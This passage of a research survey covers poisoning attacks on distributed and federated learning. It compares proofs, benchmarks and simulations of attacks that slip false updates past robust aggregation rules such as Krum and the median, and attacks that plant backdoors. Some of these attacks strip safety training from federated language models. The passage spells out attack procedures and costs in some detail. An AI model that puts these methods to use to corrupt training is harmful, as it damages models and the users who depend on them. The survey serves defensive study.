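Peng and colleagues tested these networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. When participants had entirely different classes, the weighted average was the most accurate method on the fan and the line, and among the best on a densely connected network. When participants had similar data, robust rules did better than the weighted average on the fan.

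### Why the verdicts differ

The results compare different attackers and measure different kinds of harm:

| Source | Attacker | Loss | Quantity bounded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Any dataset, or any gradients that converge | Convex, with personal models | Distance of the global model from the attacker's target | Equally powerful |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Any data, or any vectors | Smooth, with the PL inequality | Excess loss of honest workers | Same order of harm |
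| *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* | Data fixed in advance, or vectors that adapt | Convex and smooth, with bounded gradients | Effect of one honest example, and through it the error on new data | Vectors are worse if f ≥ n/3 |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 and 2026 | False labels only | Smooth, not necessarily convex | Remaining gradient of the honest loss | The average is order-optimal if honest data differ enough |

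The 2022 equivalence does not contradict the gap on unseen data, because the two proofs make different assumptions about what the poisoners know. The equivalence theorem fixes the other users' datasets and then finds a poisoned dataset that matches the gradient attack, so the false data may depend on every honest example. In the stability proof, the poisoners know the distributions of the honest data but not which examples the workers drew, and they cannot change their data when one of those examples changes. The trigger attack exploits this difference. The 2022 proof also assumes that the server simply adds up the gradients instead of using a robust rule.

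The 2024 result is compatible with the gap because it concerns how well the server can find the best direction for the honest workers. Two groups with different data can make that direction as hard to find as false vectors can. Stability depends on how strongly the final model reacts to one example, and for that it matters that poisoned gradients still come from a well-behaved loss. The 2024 analysis also assumes that honest workers draw fresh examples in every round, whereas the stability analysis assumes that they reuse a fixed dataset.

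Peng and colleagues' bound for the average is consistent with the minimum proved in 2024, although the bound is proportional to (f/n)² and the minimum to f/n, because the two papers measure honest disagreement differently. The minimum uses ζ², the average squared distance over all honest workers, while the bound uses ξ, the largest single distance. In run 2 of the ten-worker example, ζ² is 0.75 and ξ² is 2.25, because only two of the eight honest workers are far from the average. When f honest workers are far from the average in this way, ζ² is f/(n − 2f) times ξ², which accounts for the extra factor of roughly f/n in Peng and colleagues' bound.

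In that example, averaging all ten numbers produces a model of 0.4, with an excess loss of 0.08 in run 1 and 0.005 in run 2, so its worst case is better than the trimmed mean's 0.125. But if the two poisoned workers each hold 2,000,000 instead of 2, the average moves to 400,000 while the trimmed mean stays at 0. An operator who relies on the average therefore has to be sure that attackers can change only the labels.

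## Simulated attacks on robust aggregation

Proofs about lying workers bound the damage any attack can do, but the bounds are often too loose to show which rule an operator should choose. Simulations measure how much accuracy a model loses to particular attacks. Researchers designed several of these attacks to beat rules that already had a proof. The attacks succeeded without contradicting the proofs, because deviations within the proved bounds were enough to ruin the model.

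### The standard experiment

Researchers simulate a few dozen workers and divide a public image collection among them, usually MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes). They then make f of the workers malicious, choose an attack and an aggregation rule, train the model for hundreds of rounds, and test it on 10,000 images that no worker has seen. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. In *Fall of Empires*, for example, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) simulated 25 workers who each used 50 CIFAR-10 images per step. They began the attack after training had made some progress, and repeated every experiment ten times.

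This design isolates the effect of the rule, since the data, model and attack can stay the same while the rule changes. But it is artificial in several ways. Typically every worker takes part in every round, the server knows f, and the simulation gives the attackers the honest gradients. The share of attackers is often close to the theoretical limit, such as 12 out of 25 workers. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) also reports the best accuracy from any round, but a real operator would need a clean test set to identify that round.

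### Random vectors and reversed gradients

The simplest attack needs no knowledge of the honest workers. In *Phocas* (2018), six of 20 workers sent random vectors with entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 200. The six vectors partly cancel out, but they still leave an error of about 24 in every parameter when averaged with the other 14, and training with the plain average failed. Training with Krum, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean was only slightly slower than without an attack. In a model with 80,000 parameters, one of these random vectors has a length of about 57,000, so a rule that discards distant vectors will discard it.

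In *sign flipping*, the attacker computes an honest gradient and sends its negative, often scaled up, to move the model towards a higher loss. A stronger version uses the negative sum of all correct gradients, which six of 20 workers sent, multiplied by 10²⁰, in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018). Averaging also failed under this attack. Training with Krum was slower but reached the same final accuracy, because a vector of that length is even easier to discard than a random one.

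In another test in the same paper, the experimenters corrupted part of every worker's vector. Krum and MultiKrum got stuck at bad models because they had no fully honest vectors to choose from.

### Small shifts within honest variance

Baruch and colleagues hide false vectors among the honest ones. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest workers' values, and all send μ + zσ for some small z. If all workers' data come from the same source, the attackers can estimate both numbers from what their own workers would have sent honestly, without seeing the honest workers' vectors.

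The largest useful z depends on the number of attackers. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, the false value becomes the median if two of the 26 honest values lie beyond it. Baruch and colleagues calculate a maximum z of 1.75 for this case, but they treat those two values as a fraction of all 50 workers. Using only the 26 honest workers gives about 1.4.

Krum fails because the false vectors are no farther from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. Suppose ten of 50 workers attack with z = 1, and measure every parameter in units of its standard deviation. Two honest vectors differ by a squared distance of about 2 per parameter, because both vary randomly. A false vector and an honest one also differ by about 2, 1 from the shift and 1 from the honest vector's random variation. But the ten false vectors are identical, so the distance between them is zero. The original version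 of Krum, which Baruch and colleagues tested, scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 = 38 nearest neighbors, and picks the vector with the lowest score. An honest vector scores 76 per parameter. A false one scores only 58, because nine of its distances are zero, so Krum picks a false vector.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where the model's accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. The first column of results is for 20% attackers and a shift of one standard deviation, with losses given as a share of the original accuracy. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors, then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median.

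| Rule | Accuracy lost | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift. If 20% of the workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Robust rules discard honest values that lie on the other side, which gives the false ones more weight. The average is still unsafe for a server to use, because the attackers can have one worker send an enormous vector while the others continue with small shifts.

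The last column shows that small deviations can also plant a backdoor. In this test, 12 of 51 workers trained a model to put any picture with a bright square in its upper left corner into one class, while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. With the three robust rules, the final model misclassified more than 80% of pictures with the square, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was still 52% to 56%. This attack failed against averaging, but in another test on MNIST, with a shift of up to one standard deviation, the backdoor worked every time.

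### Reversing the direction of the update

A small step against the combined update reduces the loss only if the update has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point less than 90 degrees apart. Xie and colleagues point out that limiting the distance between them no longer guarantees this once the true gradient becomes smaller than that limit.

In their attack, *inner-product manipulation*, every attacker sends −ε times the average honest gradient. The best value of ε depends on the rule:

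- **Median: large ε.** Honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have an average of 0.1. If two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Only the side on which the false values lie matters, so they can be as extreme as the attackers like.
- **Krum: small ε.** Honest gradients of 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 have an average of about 0.22. If three attackers all send −0.1, Krum picks −0.1, because the three false values are identical and close to the lowest honest ones.

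For the median, Xie and colleagues prove that 12 attackers among 25 workers can reverse the expected update when the true gradient in every coordinate is smaller than 0.29 times the standard deviation of the honest values. Their simulations confirmed both weaknesses. Training with the median failed when 12 workers sent reversed gradients, and it made no progress even when they sent only zeros. If the server treats a missing vector as zeros, as in Blanchard and colleagues' model, 12 crashed workers would have the same effect.

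Krum failed against 11 attackers with a small ε but withstood the same number with a large ε. Blanchard and colleagues had tested it only against very long reversed gradients. Xie and colleagues considered an earlier test of the median too easy as well. Its attackers replaced each label with 9 minus the label, which probably produced false gradients on both sides of the honest ones and so did not consistently push the median in one direction. The plain average would again have withstood the subtle attack, since 11 attackers with ε = 0.1 shorten it by only about half.

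*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as the honest average plus a multiple of an attack vector. The attack vector is the negative standard deviation of each parameter for "A little is enough" and the negative honest average for inner-product manipulation.

Worker momentum and centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed against attacks that build up over many rounds, held up well against both. But *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack designed for this defence. The clipping limits deviations from the previous round's update. The server broadcasts that update to the workers, so attackers can use it to construct vectors that get past the limit.

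### Copying an honest worker

In the *mimic* attack, every attacker copies the same honest worker in each round, so no update is falsely computed. No filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The attack does little harm if all workers have similar data. But if ten honest workers send +1, ten send −1, and five attackers copy one of the +1s, the average moves from 0 to 0.2 and the median becomes 1.

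Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them attackers:

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

In this experiment, five attackers reduced Krum's accuracy to 37% by sending only copies of vectors that honest workers had sent. Random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 barely slowed training with Krum. Noise is easy to remove because it is far from the other vectors, but an attacker who knows what honest vectors look like can send vectors close to them.

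### A benchmark of 17 defences

Researchers who introduce an attack or a defence usually test it against a few others, in their own settings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a common benchmark called FLPoison and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They tested each pair on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either one gradient step per round or several. The workers had either similar data or uneven mixes of classes, which brought the total to 2,040 combinations.

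Eight of the attacks falsify the vectors. Five are described above, and the other three search for the most harmful vector likely to pass. The *Min-Max* attack moves a false vector away from the honest average until its largest distance to an honest vector equals the largest distance between two honest vectors. *Min-Sum* does the same with sums of squared distances, and the *Fang* attack looks for the largest deviation that Krum would still select.

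The other seven attacks falsify data, in some cases combined with manipulation of the update. All are targeted, and most plant backdoors.

The benchmark also includes defences of other kinds:

- **FLTrust** gives the server a small clean dataset. The server computes its own update from it, ignores any worker's update that points away from this one, and gives the others more weight the better they agree with it.
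- **DnC** applies spectral filtering to a random sample of the parameters, which keeps the computation manageable.
- **FLAME** groups the updates by direction, shortens long ones and adds noise to the resulting model.

The table gives averages over all attacks of each type, both training methods and both ways of dividing the data. Without an attack, the average accuracy across defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

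| Defence | False vectors: accuracy, MNIST | False vectors: accuracy, CIFAR-10 | False data: attack success, MNIST | False data: attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (no defence) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
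| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLTrust and DnC held up best against false vectors. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers on MNIST from five to 24 out of 50, the accuracy of both fell by about 1%, compared with about 20% for FLAME and 35% for Krum. Bucketing did worst, even though it had improved the proven guarantees. Allouah and colleagues point out that bucketing raises the share of false vectors. That share can then exceed what Krum tolerates, which may explain the poor result.

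Most defences failed when the data differed between workers. On MNIST with one gradient step per round, uneven data reduced the median's average accuracy under attack from 91.9% to 52.3%, FLAME's from 94.4% to 55.0% and DnC's from 95.1% to 66.1%. FLTrust's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%, but it relies on clean data that the server in a federated system may not have.

These averages treat all attacks as equally likely, and a rule that averages 60% may have withstood some attacks completely and failed against others. An attacker who knows the rule will choose an attack that defeats it. The averages are more informative about an attacker who does not know the rule. Crude methods work surprisingly well for that attacker. On CIFAR-10, random vectors reduced the average accuracy across defences to 50.3%, as much as the elaborate Fang attack did, whereas "A little is enough" only reduced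 it to 70.1%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that several defences let large random errors through because they look for suspicious patterns without using robust statistics. They also attribute the weakness of "A little is enough" to the formula for z, which gives small values. For ten attackers among 50 workers, their version gives a z of only 0.25, while Baruch and colleagues used 1 on CIFAR-10.

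Defences designed to stop false vectors sometimes stopped false data. Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan did badly against false vectors but were among the best at blocking the data attacks. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean hardly helped against the data attacks. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded on 46% of their targets even against FLTrust.

Krum's success may depend on how the attackers poisoned their data. They usually altered 20 of the 64 images in each batch, which probably made their updates stand out. But Krum let the backdoor through 95% of the time against Baruch and colleagues' attackers, who kept every parameter close to the mean.

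### Attackers who never communicate

Most of these attacks assume that the attackers share information and send coordinated vectors. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers attackers that have the same goal but never communicate, such as copies of one piece of malware on many phones. Each copy sees only its own phone's data and the successive global models the server sends out.

In each round, a compromised client does the following:

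1. It trains honestly on its own data to get a normal update.
2. It estimates how much honest updates vary. It cannot see them, so it uses the changes in the global model from one round to the next, taking a typical change plus four times the typical deviation from it, both measured with medians.
3. It moves its update by that distance in the opposite direction and sends the result.

The attackers don't need to agree on a direction, because honest updates from similar data point in roughly the same direction, so the reversed updates also roughly align with each other.

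Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets with 20% of clients compromised. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from about 95%. The Min-Max attackers could see the updates of all compromised clients.

| Defence | XFED | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.4 | 17.7 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 11.4 |
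| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The compromised clients therefore did not need to communicate to mount a strong attack. On MNIST, the coordinated Fang attack did more damage than XFED against the plain average, the median and the trimmed mean, and slightly less against MultiKrum. XFED made FLAME, one of the better defences in FLPoison, almost useless even when only 5% of clients were compromised. XFED also worked in a simulation where the server randomly selected 500 of 50,000 clients in each round.

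The Byzantine model allows any behaviour, including attacks by clients that do not communicate, so proofs for that model still apply here. XFED changes the estimate of how hard an attack is to carry out. Malware that acts alone needs no command server that defenders could detect or shut down. But it still has to reach the clients, and a fifth of all clients is a very large share for a service with millions of users.

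FLTrust was the most reliable defence against all the attacks Mouri and colleagues tried, but it depends on the server having representative clean data. On a dataset of customer purchases, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the mix of classes in the server's data became more skewed. If no clean dataset is available, they recommend MultiKrum, provided fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

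### Data that imitate a false gradient

FLPoison's data attacks are designed to cause particular mistakes, so they do not show whether false data can make a whole model useless. Farhadkhani and colleagues' equivalence theorem proved that it can if the loss is convex, but ordinary neural networks do not meet that condition. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested this using a small image-recognition network and CIFAR-10.

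Their attacker adds poisoned images to every batch of training data. The attacker knows the current model, the aggregation rule and the method of updating, but cannot see the other images in the batch. A separate set of clean images from the same source serves as a substitute. At every training step, the attacker

1. computes a malicious gradient, for example with "A little is enough", using the substitute images,
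2. starts with some images and repeatedly adjusts their pixels so that the gradient they produce comes closer to the malicious one,
3. keeps all pixel values within the range of a real image file, and adds the images to the batch.

The second step works backward from a gradient to data that would produce it. Researchers had developed this technique, called *gradient inversion*, to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that workers send. A matching image certainly exists for those gradients, since it produced them, but a malicious gradient may have no match because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than most networks have parameters.

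The imitation was good enough to destroy the model in some settings. With stochastic gradient descent, plain averaging and 1% poisoned images, the version based on "A little is enough" made training diverge in three of four runs, leaving the model no better than guessing. When 5% of the images were poisoned and MultiKrum was set to tolerate 10%, it still accepted 91% of the poisoned gradients, and the model's accuracy fell drastically.

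The attack was much weaker in other settings. With 1% of the images poisoned, two other malicious gradients, one that reverses the average and one at right angles to it, slowed training only slightly or not at all. When the attacker could send the gradients directly, all three malicious gradients reduced accuracy to about 10% at the same 1%.

The false data also did not destroy a model trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each update. Poisoning 20% of the images with the "A little is enough" version of the attack lowered the model's best result from 67.1% to 62.1% and delayed it from the 4th pass through the data to the 22nd. The attack was even weaker when the poisoned images had to resemble real ones.

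The experiment shows that having to submit data instead of vectors does not, by itself, protect a neural network from complete failure. But data poisoners usually also have to choose their data before training and cannot adapt them to the model. Bouaziz and colleagues removed this second restriction to make the comparison fair. In their experiment, poisoned images make up 1% of every batch, and the attacker designs each one for the exact model that will process it. The same image would produce a different gradient a hundred steps later and might then do little harm.

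A participant in federated learning comes closest to this attacker, because the server sends each selected client the current model and the client can then change its data. Someone who publishes a poisoned web page has no such access. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks that fixed the poison in advance only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks. They leave open how effective an attack would be if the attacker could revise the data only a few times during training.

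## Simulations with the numbers of a real federated service

Most of the simulated attacks so far gave the attacker 10% to 50% of all workers. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers argued that nobody could control that share of a large consumer service's clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. The researchers simulated attacks with much smaller shares and concluded that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with simple defences.

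### What compromising phones costs

An attacker who wants to send false vectors could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their software protections. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked phones or plant malicious code in a popular app, but would still have to evade malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could use the phones for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of the phones, but would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

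They classify attackers by whether they can falsify updates or only data, whether they can see the current model, and whether they keep adapting during training. Of the eight combinations, they consider two practical:

- **Data poisoners** falsify data once, before training, and never see the model. They don't have to break into the app, so they might reach 0.1% of clients.
- **Model poisoners** break into phones, see the model whenever the server selects one of them, and send any vector they like. They might reach 0.01%.

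Two of the other combinations are contradictory, because anyone who can falsify a phone's updates can also read the model on it. In three more, an attacker who can read the model would settle for a weaker attack than sending false vectors throughout training. In the last, the attacker would have to adapt false data to a model they cannot see.

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of compromised phones. If they are far too low, the simulations are a poor guide to the real risk.

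### Results with thousands of clients

Real federated data are private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues divided three public datasets among simulated clients with uneven mixes of classes. FEMNIST contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, whose data they split further among 34,000 clients. Purchase contains shopping records in 100 classes. In each round, the server selected 50 clients for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. The table gives the accuracy with plain averaging:

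| Dataset | Clients | No attack | 0.1% data poisoners | 0.01% model poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to the random selection of clients, because when so few clients are compromised, most rounds include none of them.

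The figures for model poisoning are less reassuring. On FEMNIST, three or four compromised clients out of 34,000 reduced accuracy by ten points. However, the detailed results in the same paper give different FEMNIST losses, about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure is also hard to interpret because it is given for 0.01% of clients being compromised, which is a tenth of a client out of 1,000.

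Each reported accuracy is the highest that the model reached in any round. Training on FEMNIST took 500 rounds, with 25,000 client selections in total. If one selection in 10,000 picks a malicious client, the chance that this happens at least once is about 92%, and it first happens after about 200 rounds on average. When the server uses plain averaging, the malicious client sends an enormous vector, which Shejwalkar and colleagues say completely poisons the model. The reported accuracy is therefore probably from before the poisoning.

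This agrees with Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one worker that sends false vectors can set the average to any value. It also shows that an operator might cope by noticing the collapse and returning to a saved copy of the model, but that would be impractical with many more phones in each round. Google trained its Japanese keyboard model with 6,500 phones per round. If 0.01% of phones could send false vectors, about 48% of the rounds would include at least one of them.

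### Norm bounding and the data cap

*Norm bounding* limits how much one client can change the average. Before averaging, the server shortens any update longer than a maximum length τ to τ, without changing its direction. If τ is 2, an update of length 10²⁰ is shortened to 2, and with 50 clients it contributes at most 0.04 to the average. Norm bounding is the same as centred clipping, except that it uses zero in place of the previous round's update.

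With 1% of clients compromised, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, whether the server used norm bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients carrying out model poisoning, to test whether small effects would accumulate. Accuracy did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm bounding.

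The other two rules have stronger proofs, but these did not predict which rule would do best. When 10% of the FEMNIST clients were compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding. Norm bounding also takes much less computation. For 5,000 clients, MultiKrum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm bounding only measures the length of each update. However, the server needs to know those lengths, and some services use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. In those services, each client would have to prove that its update is short enough.

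A cap on the number of examples each client can train on protects against data poisoners. Training on more mislabelled examples produces a longer and more harmful update, so the attackers in the table above each used 20,000 to 50,000 false examples. An honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum. Below that limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust rules, while its effect on the plain average depended on the dataset. The server cannot count the examples on a phone, so the app has to enforce the cap. This works against data poisoners because they don't alter the app, but a model poisoner can bypass the cap.

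### Fake accounts and small groups

These results assume that the service keeps out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix that before it deploys federated learning. But a service may let anyone with an account take part, and one computer can emulate many phones.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the costs. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 has the target app and real data on it. A fake client then costs $1 and a compromised one $100. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, protected the server with norm bounding, and let the attacker control 10% of all clients:

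| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

A similar model in the 2021 study reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. In the mixed attacks, the attacker trains an image generator on the data of the few compromised clients and uses its images to estimate what honest updates look like. These attacks worked even better against the coordinate-wise median. With 20% malicious clients, one compromised client and 249 fake ones reduced accuracy to 13.3% for $250, while 200 compromised clients reduced it to 10.6% for $20,000.

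The attack is this cheap because the service is small. At the same prices, an attacker would need 111 million fake clients, costing $111 million, to make up 10% of the clients in a service with a billion real ones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri can keep out that many fake clients, but think services built on less secure third-party software are vulnerable.

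When attackers are this common, random selection can help them. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server selects 25 per round, the chance that attackers form a majority in at least one of 1,000 rounds is about 31%. No robust rule can guarantee anything in such a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues had listed proofs for randomly selected clients as an open problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) provides such a proof and gives a sufficient condition on the number of clients the server selects.

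A group of hospitals or banks can keep out fake members more easily, but each real member has more influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations in which a small share of the users supplied false data. The false data had no effect, even with plain averaging, whether those users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

The simulations did not include organisations that send false vectors, because the researchers consider this impractical. An outsider would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time, and a member who cheated would breach a contract and risk prosecution. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out deliberate attacks, but a software bug at one hospital could also produce wrong vectors in every round.

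### Larger tests and unequal harm

In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues repeated the test with a small language model and posts by about 340,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 2% of the users were malicious. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2021 study, so this is not an independent confirmation. The attack also cannot have been the strongest possible, because a single malicious user can ruin a plain average by sending an enormous vector. The server selected 50 users per round, so at 2% a round includes one malicious user on average. The server applied the average with Adam, which rescales updates and may have limited the damage.

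Khan and colleagues also surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that common test conditions can exaggerate or hide the danger. About 40% of the papers used a slow training method, which gives attackers more rounds to do damage. In one earlier test on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With a faster method that needed 50 rounds, the same attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%.

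However, about 40% of the papers used only simple attacks and about 30% tested only on MNIST, which makes defences look better than they are. With 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost less than one point on MNIST but up to 50 points on other datasets.

A single accuracy figure can also hide harm to some users. In a test on FEMNIST with the trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients, overall accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, but most clients ended up below 66%. In another test, Khan and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 pictures ten times as common as each of the others. An attack lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, but the average accuracy across the ten classes fell further, from 52% to 27%, because the common class kept the overall figure up. These experiments used far more attackers than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, so they do not show how unequal the harm would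 be with 0.1% malicious clients.

### Backdoors and language models

The 2021 study measured only attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs. According to its appendix, simple mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. In an earlier attack, a single client made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time. Neither attack would noticeably change overall accuracy.

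A separate research group, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. Earlier experiments often let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. In their own tests, 1% to 10% of clients were malicious and were selected at random like the rest. They averaged the attacks' success rate over the last tenth of training.

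The attacks became less reliable, but some still worked. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, three attacks did poorly at every share of attackers, while an attack that uses rare inputs remained effective. Several attacks still succeeded often on photographs and text. On shopping records, one attack worked well only at one particular share of attackers, where it also destroyed the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice.

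Chen and colleagues simulated only 100 clients, so a single malicious client took part in about a tenth of the rounds, far more often than one phone would in a keyboard service. They did not report results for attacks on overall accuracy, so their work does not independently confirm the 2021 figures.

Other benchmarks also found that earlier experiments had overstated what attacks can do. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports previously unknown failures of both backdoor attacks and defences under practical constraints. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) examines systems in which organisations hold different information about the same people. In its tests, three attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, although earlier studies had often reported more than 80%.

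Research on language models suggests the opposite. In federated fine-tuning, clients jointly adapt an existing model, for example to follow instructions. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) shows that malicious clients can seriously weaken the model's safety training just by replacing their data with unsafe examples, which they can generate automatically. The server can hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones, but it can repair much of the damage by fine-tuning the finished model on safe examples that it generates itself.

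*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds that federated language models are highly vulnerable, and reports that existing defences are often unstable on these models' updates and miss subtle malicious behaviour. Its own defence looks for signs of malicious training in the small set of added parameters that clients train in place of the whole model. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

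These findings are compatible with those from 2021, because a model can lose its safety training and still answer ordinary questions well. The participants may also differ, since few phones can fine-tune a large language model. Organisations are more likely to take part, and each would make up a larger share of the participants.

### Which attacker to plan for

The main factual dispute is whether one malicious client can defeat plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this is incorrect for large services. Mozaffari and colleagues left plain averaging out of their experiments on the grounds that a single malicious client can destroy the model, even though Houmansadr is an author of both papers. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a malicious client can destroy the model with one enormous vector once the server selects it, and how soon that happens depends on the number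 of clients per round. It is also unclear how far accuracy on FEMNIST falls when 0.01% of clients are model poisoners, because the 2021 study gives two different answers.

Most of the other disagreements are about which attackers a service should expect and how much damage it can accept. Criminals looking for money probably have better uses for 100,000 hijacked phones, but a government or a competitor might still pay $2.5 million to damage a service. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves write that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service. By that standard, a fall from 83.4% to 73.4% is a serious loss. The provider might never notice the smaller fall, because it would not know what accuracy was possible.

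An operator can adopt norm bounding without settling these questions. When nobody attacked in the 2021 study, norm bounding reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as the plain average, whereas Krum reached 46.9%. Protection against attacks in which a tenth or more of the clients are malicious is harder to justify for a service with a billion phones than for one with a thousand accounts or ten hospitals.

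## Experiments with poisoned training sets

In ordinary centralised training, one developer collects a dataset and runs the training code, so no worker can send a false vector. The participant that may be faulty is instead a document, a label, or the person who supplied it. Here n is the number of training examples and f is the number of false ones.

Corrupted training examples can do much more harm when somebody chooses them than when they are random. Image classifiers have learned from data in which random wrong labels vastly outnumbered the right ones. Yet 250 chosen documents planted a behaviour in a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

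### Random and chosen errors in equal numbers

In 2017, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that a neural network could still recognise more than 90% of MNIST digits after training with 100 random labels added for every correct one. The 100 random labels are spread across ten classes, so each incorrect class has about ten labels and the correct class has about 11. Over a large dataset, the network can learn the correct class from this small difference.

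Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random errors with the same number of chosen ones. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection with pictures of clothes. In one test they gave randomly selected images a random wrong label. In the other they added a small white square to a corner of the selected images and labelled them all as class 0. The table shows the results in per cent when 20% of the images were false:

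| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
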